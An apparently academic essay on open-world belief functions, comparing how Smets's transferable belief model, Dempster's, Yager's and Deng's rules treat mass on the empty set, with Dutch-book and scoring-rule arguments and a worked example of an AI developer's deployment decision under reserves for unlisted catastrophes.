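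Of the 0.92, 0.90 comes from the refuted forecast of a quiet year, so a board would be wrong to read the whole figure as belief in an unlisted catastrophe and conclude that the cause was almost certainly something the analysts had missed. Normalising errs in the opposite direction, because it divides the remaining 0.08 by itself and leaves nothing for unlisted causes. If the analysts had instead put their original 0.02 on an explicit fifth outcome, "some other catastrophe", normalising would have given that outcome 0.02/0.10, or 20%.

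Kruse, Nauck and Klawonn (2013), in *Reasoning with Mass Distributions*, first presented in 1991, object to Smets's rule on similar grounds. They argue that mass transferred to the empty set shows that some experts were wrong before the update and does not describe the present situation. They normalise so that these errors do not weaken belief in what the other experts said. They also complain that in an open world an expert can never be wrong, presumably because the true answer might always be unlisted. Their diagnosis fits the 0.90 well but not the 0.02, which the analysts had set aside before anything happened, and normalising deletes both.

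### Smets's case against normalising

Smets traced the decision to give up normalisation to a conversation with Zadeh and another theorist, Ronald Yager, in a restaurant in Acapulco in 1980. The 1992 paper on unnormalised beliefs gives two arguments for the decision.

One argument against normalising rests on the definition of plausibility as the most support that an outcome could come to have, so new evidence should not be able to raise it. In the running example, the plausibility of a listed catastrophe was 0.08, and after the catastrophe it is still 0.08 under Smets's rule, whereas normalising would raise it to 1. Smets concedes that this argument "can be questioned", since it depends on one particular definition. Someone who has just learned that a catastrophe did happen may well find 0.08 stranger than 1.

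The other argument concerns mixtures. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides which of two medical reports is the right one to use. One report assigns 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to tumour, and the other assigns 1 to concussion. Their average is 0.45 for meningitis, 0.05 for tumour and 0.5 for concussion. Then a test rules out meningitis. Smets requires that averaging the reports and then updating give the same result as updating each report and then averaging.

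- Without normalisation, both orders give tumour 0.05, concussion 0.5 and the empty set 0.45.
- With normalisation, updating first gives tumour 0.5, while averaging first gives tumour 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09.

A Bayesian would reply that the two orders should give different results. The test result is evidence against the report that favoured meningitis, so it lowers the chance that the coin picked that report from 1/2 to 1/11. Smets's requirement keeps the chance at 1/2 despite this evidence.

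The requirement also excludes less than Smets claimed. The proof that none of the stranded mass may return to the remaining outcomes assumes that any redistribution would add the same amount to the belief in every set. But the analyst could move the stranded 0.45 to the set "concussion or tumour" without dividing it between them. This would increase the belief in the pair but not in either illness alone, and both orders would still give the same result. The mixture argument therefore counts against Dempster's division, but it does not show that the mass belongs on the empty set. Only the plausibility argument rules out moving the mass to the pair.

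Smets also considered a "contradictory" state that would absorb the stranded mass, and concluded that it had to be the empty set. Any other such state would lie outside the frame, which the proof treats as impossible. But an analyst whose list may be incomplete would want a state outside the frame.

### Conflict, or something nobody listed

Smets mainly reads m(∅) as contradiction in the evidence. If one person reports that the answer is in A and another reports that it is not, all the mass goes to the empty set, because the two reports together justify no support for either answer. Smets treats a large m(∅) as a reason to re-examine the evidence, and perhaps to discount or drop the least reliable source. There is no sharp threshold for doing this, and the model does not identify the source at fault. In *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, an annotated list last updated in 2005,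 Smets still describes the mass on the empty set as "the measure of conflict". Two papers on the list use it, without needing a missing outcome, to work out which sensor reports concern the same object. If two reports conflict strongly, they probably come from different objects.

Smets's short passage on incomplete frames is harder to reconcile with this. It links m(∅) to the belief that would have gone to the missing possibilities, and treats adopting a list as implicitly conditioning on it. But conditioning moves mass that has already been assigned, and nobody has assigned mass to possibilities they have not thought of. Only a better-informed person who started from the full set could calculate m(∅) this way. So the passage explains what a reserve on the empty set could mean, but doesn't give the analyst a way to calculate one.

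Which meaning the mass has can depend on how the question to the experts is worded. *Open World Dempster-Shafer Using Complementary Sets* (Skau, Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early form of the Los Alamos guide's notation for "anything except" statements. The paper's conference slides use a variant of Zadeh's example in which two medical experts are asked the question in two ways. When they say what the illness probably is, one says meningitis and the other says tumour, so their opinions conflict and the empty set gets 0.9999. When they say what it is not, one rules out tumour and probably concussion, and the other rules out meningitis and probably concussion. These statements don't conflict at all, and the same 0.9999 goes to "none of the three".

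They also tested the distinction on real measurements of iris flowers. They trained one classifier to recognise the species Versicolor and another Virginica, each without seeing the other species. Of twenty Versicolor flowers in the test, both classifiers accepted two and both rejected another two. On a frame of just these two species, Smets's rule would put the mass for all four flowers on the empty set. The two flowers that both classifiers accepted are cases of conflict. The two that both rejected look like members of an unlisted species, but they were Versicolor, so even this signal can mislead. Both classifiers also rejected twenty flowers of a third species, Setosa, and when the researchers added a Setosa classifier, it accepted all of them.

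For AI hazards, this favours evidence that excludes causes. Suppose three teams investigate a catastrophe. One rules out biological misuse, another a cyberattack, and the third a misaligned model. Together their findings support an unlisted cause, though no team has proposed one. If three forecasters each named a different favourite from the list, their combined opinions would also put mass on the empty set, but they would not support an unlisted cause.

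### A panel in perfect agreement

The empty-set mass can grow even when the sources do not disagree. Suppose each source gives 0.6 to x and 0.4 to y. A product survives only if every source contributes its mass on the same outcome, so after n sources

m(∅) = 1 − 0.6ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ.

| Sources | Mass on x | Mass on y | Mass on ∅ | x after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 |
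| 2 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.010 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 0.994 | 0.98 |

Now let x be a cyberattack and y biological misuse, and let the sources be experts forecasting the cause of the first AI catastrophe. Ten experts with identical opinions, none of whom suspects a third cause, would produce an empty-set mass of 0.994. A developer that interpreted this mass as belief in an unlisted hazard could increase that belief by inviting more experts. The mass grows faster if the experts disagree. If one expert assigns 0.9 to a cyberattack and 0.1 to biological misuse, and a second assigns the reverse, the mass is already 0.82.

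Daniel (2016), in *A Relationship of Conflicting Belief Masses to Open World Assumption*, makes the same point with a die. Two people both believe the die is fair and give each face 1/6. Combining their beliefs leaves 1/36 on each face and 5/6 on the empty set. If that mass meant an unlisted outcome, two people who agree that the die is ordinary would jointly expect it to land on an edge or a corner. The mass instead arises because each person divides belief among mutually exclusive outcomes. This effect is called auto-conflict, and Daniel and Kratochvíl (2020), in *Hidden Conflicts of Belief Functions*, study it along with other conflicts inside a single belief function.

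Part of the trouble comes from treating the experts as separate sources of evidence. In *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, Denœux (2007) stresses that both Dempster's rule and Smets's assume distinct sources, so that no piece of evidence counts twice. Dempster had already warned against treating "opinions of different people based on overlapping experiences" as independent. Experts on AI risk read the same evaluations and incident reports, and many of them talk to each other, so a panel of ten supplies far fewer than ten separate bodies of evidence. For such cases, Denœux proposes a "cautious" rule, under which combining two identical mass functions gives the same mass function back, provided that some mass lies on the whole frame. But even if the experts were independent, mass on the empty set would not show that an outcome is missing, because two people could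 form their views of the die separately and still end up with 5/6 on the empty set.

### Mass that never comes back

The empty set has nothing in common with any other set, so ∅ ∩ X = ∅ for every X. In the combination rule this makes it absorbing: whatever one source puts on the empty set stays there, whatever the other sources report. If two sources start with a and b on the empty set, the combined mass is at least

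1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

If two analysts both hold the masses of the running example, including the reserve of 0.02, combining their masses raises the empty-set mass to about 0.113. The two reserves account for 0.040 of this. The other 0.073 is conflict, nearly all of it between one analyst's 0.90 on no catastrophe and the other's 0.04 on specific catastrophes. With five such analysts the total is 0.27, and with ten it is 0.46, so the rule turns their shared 2% case for something off the list into nearly even odds.

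Evidence that the list is complete cannot reduce the reserve either. Suppose the developer commissions a long search for unlisted hazards and it finds none. The strongest report the searchers can make on this frame is m(Ω) = 1, meaning that the answer is on the list. Combining that report with the analysts' masses changes nothing, because the intersection of any set with Ω is the set itself. The analysts could lower the 0.02 by hand or remove it entirely by normalising, but the combination rule gives them no way to reduce it partially. The reserve is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a model has become safer to release, since evidence can raise it but never lower it.

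### Where else the mass could go

Yager's rule transfers the conflicting mass to the whole frame. Zadeh's patient then has 0.0001 on tumour and 0.9999 on "one of the three illnesses", which removes the false certainty and reflects how little the doctors have settled. Smets's *About Updating* illustrates the idea with the election in which two candidates died. If the officials ban blank ballots, the thirteen voters who had considered only the dead candidates must choose someone from the list, and nobody knows whom. The most that candidate *c* could receive therefore rises from 65% to 78%. The transfer is unsuitable for unlisted hazards because it takes all the conflicting mass, which could be a sign of a missing hazard, and assigns it to the claim that the answer is on the list. Denœux also notes that alternative rules of this kind are generally not associative, so the result can depend on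 the order in which the analysts combine their sources.

Yong Deng's *Generalized Evidence Theory* starts from a case in which conflict really does come from a missing outcome. A country knows three types of enemy fighter, and the enemy has secretly built a fourth. When the new aircraft flies past, one radar identifies it as type A and another as type C. Deng wants sources to be able to put mass on the empty set from the outset, and changes the combination rule to

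m(∅) = m₁(∅) m₂(∅).

The rule then rescales the masses on listed outcomes so that all the masses sum to 1. This keeps ordinary disagreement from being counted as belief in the unknown, so the two people with the fair die get zero on the empty set instead of 5/6. But two analysts who each reserve 0.02 for the empty set end up with 0.0004, and a single analyst who reserves nothing cancels everyone else's reserve. If no source puts mass on the empty set, the rule reduces to Dempster's and again assigns all belief to a tumour in Zadeh's example.

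Deng's rule makes an exception for total conflict and puts all the mass on the empty set, which makes the result jump. If each doctor gives tumour 0.01, the rule makes a tumour certain, but if both lower that to zero, it makes an unlisted illness certain. Likewise, the conflict between the two radars points to a new aircraft only if it is total. If both gave even a little mass to the same third type, the result would no longer point to a new aircraft.

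Daniel, like Wilson, recommends a catch-all. Someone who knows only European animals and sees a zebra might put mass on "a horse or something new", and on seeing an elephant might put it on "something new" alone. The frame could have several such entries, such as a new mammal and a new bird. Threat modellers could likewise separate an unknown kind of misuse from an unknown kind of accident. Conflict still goes to the empty set, but it is no longer mixed with doubt about whether the list is complete. Daniel also finds that the simple reading of the empty set would be correct only if every set tacitly included the unlisted possibility. "Heads" would then mean "heads or something new", and the belief in heads alone would always be zero.

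Skau, Armstrong and colleagues make the same separation using complementary sets, without adding a new element. In one of their invented examples, Smets's rule would put 0.07 on the empty set. In their notation, 0.03 of this is conflict between a source that supports "A or B" and one that supports C. The other 0.04 comes from combining "anything but A" with "anything but B or C", which together suggest an outcome outside the frame, so only this 0.04 is evidence of a gap in the list.

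These repairs let an expert express doubt about the list, but they do not specify how to combine several experts' doubts. The table compares the results for Zadeh's patient and for two identical analysts from the running example, each starting with a reserve of 0.02.

| Method | Zadeh's patient | Analysts' reserve afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | tumour 1 | none, closed list |
| Smets | tumour 0.0001, ∅ 0.9999 | 0.113, mixed with conflict |
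| Yager | tumour 0.0001, whole frame 0.9999 | none, closed list |
| Deng | tumour 1 | 0.0004 |
| Extra outcome, then Dempster's rule | tumour 1 | 0.00045 |
| Plain average | meningitis 0.495, concussion 0.495, tumour 0.01 | 0.02 |

An extra outcome almost vanishes under Dempster's rule because the rule treats the second analyst's view as independent evidence and strengthens whatever both analysts favour, which here is the outcome "no catastrophe". That would be reasonable for two independent tests, but when two colleagues have read the same reports, it discards a doubt they share. A plain average keeps the reserve at 0.02 however many identical analysts there are, and falls if one of them later reduces their own reserve. However, under averaging, agreement between independent sources never increases confidence.

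The choice of rule affects what analysts report, but it may matter less for what they decide. Smets bases decisions on the pignistic probability, which is calculated by first normalising the masses. Even if the unnormalised rule puts 0.9999 on the empty set for Zadeh's patient, the tumour therefore gets a pignistic probability of 1.

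## The murder of Mr Jones and the betting case for coherence

A crime boss wants Mr Jones dead and has three killers to choose from: Mary, Peter and Paul. The boss tosses a fair coin. Heads means Mary and tails means one of the men, but nobody else knows how the boss would choose between Peter and Paul. After the murder, the police establish that Peter has an alibi. How strongly should a detective now suspect Mary?

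Smets used this example to distinguish his transferable belief model from Bayesian probability. His model gives Mary 0.5, and the most natural Bayesian calculation gives 2/3. The disagreement is about how beliefs turn into bets, not about reserves, since the list of suspects is complete. But how beliefs turn into bets also determines what happens to a reserve when somebody has to decide.

### From masses to bets

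The coin justifies two masses before the alibi: 0.5 on {Mary} and 0.5 on {Peter, Paul}. Nothing justifies dividing the second, but a detective who has to bet on Peter needs a number for Peter alone. Smets supplies one with the pignistic probability (*pignus* is Latin for a bet):

BetP(ω) = Σ m(A) / (|A| (1 − m(∅))), over all A that contain ω.

Here |A| is the number of outcomes in A. The formula shares each mass equally among the members of its set, then divides by 1 − m(∅) so that the results sum to one. In the murder case m(∅) is zero, and the probabilities are 0.5 for Mary and 0.25 for each man.

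Smets (2013), in *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty*, first presented in 1989, accepts the Bayesian result that coherent decisions require probabilities, but denies that it governs belief when no decision is due. The model therefore has two levels, "credal" for holding beliefs and "pignistic" for acting on them. If a witness who is 70% reliable testifies that a killer is male, a Bayesian who starts from even odds arrives at 0.85, which is 0.7 plus half of the remaining 0.3. Smets also reaches a pignistic probability of 0.85, but puts the belief at 0.7 because only that much comes from the testimony.

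When the police clear Peter, the new betting probabilities depend on whether we update the masses or the old betting probabilities. Smets updates the masses first, so the 0.5 on {Peter, Paul} moves to Paul, and Mary and Paul each get a betting probability of 0.5. A Bayesian updates the betting probabilities directly. Peter's probability of being innocent was 0.75, so Mary's probability rises to 0.5/0.75, or 2/3.

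### Whether the alibi is evidence about the coin

Smets's answer is appealing because the coin was fair and an alibi for Peter does not seem to bear on how it landed. Voorbraak (2013), in *Probabilistic Belief Change*, a paper from 1999, argues that the alibi does matter, since clearing one of the men makes a male killer less likely.

Suppose that Peter is certain to have an alibi if he is innocent. How much the alibi reveals then depends on the boss's habits:

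| What the boss does on tails | Probability of Mary after the alibi |
|---|---|
| always sends Peter | 1 |
| sends either man with equal probability | 2/3 |
| always sends Paul | 1/2 |

A detective who knows nothing about these habits can say only that the probability that Mary is the killer lies between 0.5 and 1. Smets's 0.5 is the bottom of that range, and it is correct as a probability only if the boss would never have sent Peter.

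Voorbraak distinguishes two ways of learning that help to explain this. One starts from all the probability distributions that fit the evidence and updates each by Bayes' rule, which here puts the probability of Mary's guilt between 0.5 and 1. The other, called constraining, keeps only the distributions that already made the new information certain. If the new information is that Peter is innocent, constraining gives Mary exactly 0.5. That would suit learning that Peter was never available for the job, rather than learning that he did not do it.

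Smets knew the distinction, and used an example with three soldiers and three guard posts to compare learning that a post is inaccessible with looking at it and finding it empty. The model gives the same beliefs in both cases. Smets expected probabilists to agree about the inaccessible post but object about the empty one, because an empty post is evidence about which soldier is on duty. Smets replied that nobody had supplied a probability distribution over where each soldier would go, and that assuming one already means claiming information.

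This is a fair defence of a belief that records only justified support, but it is harder to extend to the bets. When the detective prices a bet on Peter at 0.25, the formula splits the mass on the two men equally, as if the boss chose between them at random. After the alibi, the detective bets as if the boss would always have chosen Paul.

### Four prices that sum to 0.98

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. The argument that degrees of belief should obey the probability rules to avoid a Dutch book goes back to Frank Ramsey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* says that Ramsey mentioned the danger only in passing, and that the argument assumes a link between belief and betting prices. Smets rejects that link at the credal level, so a bookmaker can try to exploit only the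 pignistic prices.

In the running example, if the analysts share out the 0.04 on the whole frame but skip the division, their prices are 0.91 for N, 0.02 for B, 0.03 for C and 0.02 for S, which sum to 0.98. Each is the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the outcome occurs.

A bookmaker buys all four tickets from the analysts for 0.98. If one of the four outcomes occurs, the analysts pay out 1 and lose 0.02. If the unlisted financial collapse happens instead, the tickets are worthless and the analysts keep the 0.98. They are certain to lose only if the frame is exhaustive, which an analyst with an open frame refuses to assume. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes calling an agent incoherent only if the bets would lose under any interpretation of the claims involved. The four prices pass that test too, since logic alone does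 not guarantee that one of the four claims is true.

The analysts can sell a fifth ticket, "none of these", at 0.02, so that the five prices sum to one and are ordinary probabilities. But if they regard the empty set as a contradiction and price the fifth ticket at zero, a bookmaker who takes all five tickets makes them lose 0.02 in every possible case. Whether the undivided prices are coherent therefore depends on what the 0.02 on the empty set means.

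Smets's 1989 paper has no division in its formula, and its axioms require the prices to sum to one only when the frame is exhaustive. The division appears in the 2000 account that also gives the witness example, and it raises the four prices to about 0.929, 0.020, 0.031 and 0.020. Anyone who buys all four tickets now pays 1, gets 1 back if a listed outcome occurs, and gets nothing if the collapse happens, so the buyer can lose but never win. The divided prices are fair only if the bookmaker cancels the bets and returns the money whenever something unlisted happens, which makes them probabilities conditional on the list being complete. A developer cannot undo a release after an unlisted catastrophe.

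The division also undermines Smets's own argument for the formula. Suppose two friends will toss a coin, the winner will visit you, and you must buy a drink in advance. You could work out betting probabilities for each friend's choice and average them, or average your beliefs first and convert the result. Smets requires both methods to give the same answer, and argues that anyone who accepts expected utility has to accept this requirement (Smets 2005). The formula meets it in a closed world. Now suppose that for the first friend you put 0.5 on coke and 0.5 on the empty set, because the friend may want something that isn't on the menu, while the second will certainly want wine.

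- Converting first gives coke 1 for one friend and wine 1 for the other, so the average is 0.5 for each drink.
- Averaging first leaves 0.25 on coke, 0.5 on wine and 0.25 on the empty set, and the division then gives coke 1/3 and wine 2/3.

Without the division, both routes give prices of 0.25 for coke and 0.5 for wine. The requirement is therefore a reason to use the undivided prices, which allow for a fifth ticket.

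### Prices that depend on the frame

Sharing a mass equally also makes the prices depend on how finely the analysts split the frame. If they split S into two kinds of sabotage without learning anything new, the 0.04 on the whole frame is shared among five outcomes instead of four, and the undivided price of a listed catastrophe rises from 0.07 to 0.072. Denœux's review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) treats this sensitivity as a drawback of the method.

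Smets gives the example of a guard at a power plant who sees two unfamiliar alarms. One means that circuit C is in one of two states, so the guard gives state C1 a probability of 1/2. The other means that circuit D is in one of three states, so D1 gets 1/3. The guard then learns from the manual that C1 and D1 always occur together. According to Smets, this changes neither probability. If the guard would still trade at both prices, a bookmaker could sell the guard a ticket on C1 at 1/2, buy one on D1 from the guard at 1/3, and make 1/6 for certain.

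Smets blocks this with a "betting frame", which lists separately each outcome that someone could bet on separately. When bets on both circuits are available, the frame has three joint states, each with probability 1/3, and the probability of C1 drops to 1/3. This avoids the sure loss, but the price of a bet on one circuit now depends on whether someone is also taking bets on the other.

### Buying at 2/3 and selling at 1/2

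In the murder case, before the police check Peter's alibi, the detective prices a bet on Mary's guilt at 0.5 and a bet on Peter's innocence at 0.75. These imply a price of 2/3 for a conditional ticket that pays 1 if Mary is the killer and is refunded if Peter is. The bookmaker sells the detective this ticket. Once the police clear Peter, the detective's price for Mary drops to 1/2, and the bookmaker buys the ticket back at that price. The detective has lost 1/6, but only if Peter is innocent.

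To spread the loss over both cases, the bookmaker also sells the detective a ticket that pays 1/6 if Peter is innocent, at a price of 0.75 × 1/6, or 1/8.

| | Peter innocent | Peter guilty |
|---|---|---|
| conditional ticket on Mary, bought at 2/3 and sold at 1/2 | −1/6 | 0 |
| ticket on Peter's innocence | +1/24 | −1/8 |
| total | −1/8 | −1/8 |

The detective loses 1/8 either way, and the bookmaker needed no information that the detective lacked. But the book depends on the police being certain to clear Peter if he is innocent. If they might fail to, the detective might never sell the conditional ticket, and would then gain 3/8 if Mary turned out to be the killer.

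Developers can lose money through the same pattern of choices, even though they don't face bookmakers. For example, a developer might sign a contract for a safeguard, conditional on a test result, then cancel at a loss when that result arrives.

### Smets's reply

Paul Snow published a Dutch book against the pignistic method, and Simon Parsons discussed it in a book. Smets wrote to Parsons that the problem had "already been described and solved" in a 1993 paper, and Parsons posted the reply among the book's corrections. The paper's title claims that "No Dutch Book can be built against the TBM" (the transferable belief model), although the model does not update by Bayes' rule. Smets describes the paper in the annotated list of papers as solving the problem of decisions made over time.

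In one sense the claim is right. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with pointing out in 1967 that an agent can adopt any new probability function after learning something without becoming vulnerable to a book based on that function. The detective's prices after the alibi are 0.5 and 0.5, and nobody can build a book from those alone. But Paul Teller reported in 1973 that an agent can suffer a sure loss if it commits in advance to an updating rule other than Bayes' and bets both before and after getting the new information. Smets's model has such a rule, and anyone who knows it can calculate, before the police report arrives, that Mary's price will be 0.5.

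Refusing conditional bets doesn't help the detective, because ordinary bets can reproduce the conditional ticket. A ticket that pays 1 if Mary did it costs 0.5, and one that pays 2/3 if Peter did it costs 1/6. The two together cost 2/3 and pay exactly what the conditional ticket pays.

Quoting a conditional price of 0.5 from the start does not work either. Mary's guilt implies Peter's innocence, so the price of a bet on Mary's guilt should equal the conditional price times the price of a bet on Peter's innocence. If Mary's guilt is priced at 0.5, both on its own and given Peter's innocence, then Peter's innocence must be priced at 1. At any lower price, a bookmaker can win using only bets placed before the police report.

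The remaining way to avoid the sure loss is to plan ahead. Before the report, the detective uses the current betting probabilities to decide what to do in each case, and afterwards keeps to the plan. But this means refusing to sell the ticket for less than 2/3, as Bayes' rule recommends, so the 0.5 doesn't affect the decision. In 1989, Smets had justified the two levels by pointing out that they lead to different decisions from a single level, and gave the Jones murder as an example. So when someone has offered bets in advance, the detective can't both avoid the sure loss and act on the model's update.

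How serious this is depends on how one interprets the Dutch book. Mahtani's account supports the Dutch book arguments for the probability rules but leaves open whether a similar argument supports updating by Bayes' rule. The case against the detective is also weaker if the alibi came as a complete surprise, since nobody could have planned for it or taken bets on it. Analysts can rarely use that excuse for threat models, because they commission tests and investigations and know the possible results in advance.

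### Separate prices for buying and selling

Both Dutch books rely on the agent being willing to buy or sell a given ticket at the same price. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* drops that assumption. For Walley, a lower probability is the most an agent would pay for a ticket, and an upper probability is the least the agent would accept to sell it.

Belief can serve as the highest buying price and plausibility as the lowest selling price. In the running example, the analysts would pay up to 0.90 for a ticket on "no catastrophe" and would sell one for 0.94 or more. Buying tickets on all four outcomes costs them 0.94, and selling all four brings in 1.10, so neither produces a sure loss. The reserve still needs an open frame, because the analysts would sell a ticket on "one of these four" for 0.98 and would certainly lose money if the list were complete.

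Walley's approach also prevents a Dutch book over time. Before the alibi, the detective would pay at most 0.5 for the conditional ticket on Mary, so the bookmaker cannot sell it to the detective at 2/3. The detective would not sell the ticket for less than 1, and both prices stay the same after the alibi.

The drawback is that the theory can leave people unable to decide. If someone offers the analysts a ticket on "no catastrophe" at 0.92, it recommends neither buying nor selling. In the murder case, learning something true and relevant makes the detective less able to choose. Before the alibi, Mary's probability was exactly 0.5 because of the coin, but afterwards it lies anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

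Smets rejected this reading of belief, as the opening section described. His pignistic formula always gives a definite recommendation because it splits the mass on a set equally among its members. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) notes that this leaves no parameter for a decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity. A cautious board and a bold one with the same masses and utilities would have to make the same choice. With Walley's prices they could choose differently, for example if the cautious board approved a release only when it looked acceptable even at the upper probability of catastrophe. The board would have to adopt that rule separately, because the prices do not supply it.

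### Lindley's penalty for bad forecasts

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave an argument for coherence that doesn't involve betting, so it avoids the objection some people raise to Dutch books, that nobody is obliged to bet. His 1982 paper, *Scoring Rules and the Inevitability of Probability*, considers people who express uncertainty as numbers and receive a penalty based on how far those numbers are from the truth. Under broad conditions, the numbers have to be probabilities, or convertible into probabilities by a change of scale. Otherwise, some other set of numbers would have earned a lower penalty whatever happened.

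Squared error is the simplest such penalty. Suppose the detective forecasts 0.5 for Mary and 0.75 for Peter's innocence, then forecasts 0.5 for Mary again if the police clear Peter. The last forecast counts only if they do. Forecasts of 0.44, 0.78 and 0.56 would have done better in every case:

| Killer | Penalty for 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 | Penalty for 0.44, 0.78, 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.5625 | 0.5556 |
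| Paul | 0.5625 | 0.5556 |
| Peter | 0.8125 | 0.8020 |

The second set is almost exactly coherent, since 0.78 × 0.56 is about 0.44.

Lindley's argument counts against the reserve, which leaves the prices totalling 0.98, only if the list is complete. The same was true of the Dutch book. Adding 0.005 to each of the four undivided prices makes them sum to one and lowers the penalty by 0.0001 whichever listed outcome occurs. If something unlisted occurs, all four forecasts should have been zero, and the increase raises the penalty by 0.0099.

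Smets could reply that credal beliefs are not forecasts and that nobody should score them. That reply applies to the 0.7 in the witness example, which measures how much support the testimony gives, but not to the detective's three forecasts, because they are pignistic probabilities, which exist to guide action.

### Which rules the open world breaks

Two of the ways Smets's model departs from probability also occur when m(∅) = 0, so keeping a reserve does not cause them.

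| Rule of probability | Beliefs | Betting prices |
|---|---|---|
| no number is negative | kept | kept |
| probabilities of non-overlapping outcomes add up | given up because of mass on larger sets, in open and closed worlds | kept |
| the listed outcomes together have probability one | given up in an open world | given up without the division, restored by it |
| prices after new evidence match the earlier conditional prices | does not apply, since beliefs are not prices | given up in open and closed worlds |

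Only the third rule depends on the reserve. Without the division, the prices satisfy every other rule for bets placed at one time, and adding a fifth outcome with a probability of 0.02 makes them satisfy the third as well.

The mismatch over time appears in the running example. Before the release, the pignistic probability of a cyberattack, given a listed catastrophe, is 0.03/0.07, or about 0.429. If the analysts then learn that "no catastrophe" is false, they update the masses and get about 0.417. The difference arises because the 0.04 on the whole frame is first shared among four outcomes and later among three. The 0.02 that the analysts hold in reserve has no effect on this difference.

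An open frame causes a much larger mismatch if the analysts use m(∅) as the price of the fifth ticket both before and after an update. Their prices before the release imply that, if a catastrophe happens, the chance that it came from an unlisted hazard is about 22% (0.02/0.09 ≈ 0.22). Once a catastrophe happens, Smets's rule raises m(∅) to 0.92, as calculated earlier. A bookmaker who had bought the conditional ticket from them at 0.22 could then sell it back at 0.92. If the analysts had listed the fifth outcome explicitly and updated by Bayes' rule, its probability after the catastrophe would still be 22%.

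## A deployment decision worked with and without the reserve

Suppose the developer in the running example must decide whether to release its model. Deploying the model brings a benefit of 8 units, a catastrophe of any kind brings a loss of 100, and holding the model back yields 0. The developer receives the benefit even if a catastrophe follows, so deployment yields 8 in a year without a catastrophe and −92 in a year with one. A developer that maximises its expected payoff will deploy if the probability of a catastrophe is below 8/100, or 0.08.

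The payoffs, like the masses, are artificial. They put the decision close enough to the threshold for deployment that the treatment of the 0.02 can change it.

### Four treatments of the same 0.02

Before the analysts set aside a reserve, N has a mass of 0.92, the three specific catastrophes have 0.04 between them, and the whole frame has the remaining 0.04, which is the ignorance mass. Three of the four outcomes are catastrophes, so sharing the ignorance mass equally among the outcomes adds 0.03 to the catastrophes' total. The probability of a catastrophe is then 0.07, the expected payoff is 8 − 7 = +1, and the board deploys.

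Now the analysts move 0.02 from N to a reserve. If they put it on the empty set and follow Smets, the pignistic formula divides by 0.98. The probability of a catastrophe rises to 0.07/0.98, or about 0.0714. The payoff is +0.86, so the board still deploys.

If they add a catch-all, "some other catastrophe", and give it the 0.02, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.09. The payoff is −1, so the board holds the model back.

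They could also add the 0.02 to the mass on the whole frame, as Yager's rule does with conflict. The frame then has 0.06, three quarters of which counts as catastrophe. That brings the total for catastrophe to 0.085 and the payoff to −0.5, so the board holds back again.

The fourth treatment leaves the 0.06 on the frame and declines to share it out. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux's review, defines a lower expectation, which values each set of outcomes at its worst payoff, and an upper expectation, which values it at its best:

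lower = 0.90 × 8 + 0.04 × (−92) + 0.06 × (−92) = −2

upper = 0.90 × 8 + 0.04 × (−92) + 0.06 × 8 = +4

The range includes the 0 that the developer gets by holding back, so it does not settle the matter.

| Treatment of the 0.02 | Probability of a catastrophe | Payoff of deploying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty set, pignistic probability | 0.0714 | +0.86 | deploy |
| catch-all | 0.09 | −1 | hold |
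| whole frame, shared equally | 0.085 | −0.5 | hold |
| whole frame, not shared | 0.04 to 0.10 | −2 to +4 | undecided |

All four treatments would favour release if the benefit were 20 units and holding back if it were 3. The pignistic probability and the catch-all lead to different choices only if the benefit is between about 7.1 and 9. This range is narrow because the listed catastrophes account for most of the risk. If safeguards cut the probability of those catastrophes to 0.001 and the reserve stayed at 0.02, the pignistic probability of a catastrophe would be about 0.001 and the catch-all probability would be 0.021, roughly twenty times as high.

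### How large a reserve changes the choice

Suppose the analysts take a reserve of size r from N. The board deploys if the probability of a catastrophe is below 0.08 and holds back otherwise.

- With a catch-all, 0.07 + r = 0.08, so r = 0.01.
- With the reserve on the whole frame and shared equally, 0.07 + 0.75r = 0.08, so r is about 0.013.
- With pignistic probability, 0.07/(1 − r) = 0.08, so r = 0.125.

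A board that uses pignistic probability would therefore need a reserve more than twelve times as large before it stopped the release. Even this weak effect depends on which sets the analysts took the mass from. If they had taken it from every set in proportion, the division would restore the original figures exactly, and no reserve, however large, would change the board's decision.

Adding a reserve can also make deployment look better. Suppose the analysts start with no reserve, then decide that half of the 0.04 they had placed on specific catastrophes should point to something unlisted. They move 0.02 from those catastrophes to the empty set. The pignistic probability of a catastrophe falls to 0.05/0.98, or about 0.051, and the payoff of deploying rises from +1 to +2.90, even though the analysts are no less worried about a catastrophe. If they had moved the 0.02 to a catch-all instead,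 the payoff would have stayed at +1.

### No payoff for the empty set

Calculating an expected payoff requires a payoff for every outcome. N has a payoff of 8, and B, C and S have payoffs of −92 each. The empty set contains no outcome, so the analysts have no payoff to multiply by its mass of 0.02. The general theory provides no payoff for it either. Denœux's review assumes throughout that m(∅) = 0, and its general formula for valuing an option sums over only the non-empty sets.

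The board deploys mainly because the analysts left the empty set out of the sum. This has the same effect as giving it a payoff of 0, which is what the developer gets by holding back, so the analysts have in effect assumed that if something unlisted happens, the release will have made no difference. Dividing by 0.98 does not change the decision. Without the division, the payoff of deploying is 0.91 × 8 + 0.07 × (−92) = +0.84, and the board still deploys. Both options use the same masses, so skipping the division shrinks both totals by 2% and cannot change their order.

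Giving the empty set the payoff of a catastrophe changes the total to 0.84 − 0.02 × 92 = −1, the same as with a catch-all. So the reserve can affect the decision once it has a payoff, but it then differs from a catch-all only in notation. With a reserve of 0.02, holding back becomes the better choice once an unlisted catastrophe does more than 50 units of harm, half the harm of a listed one.

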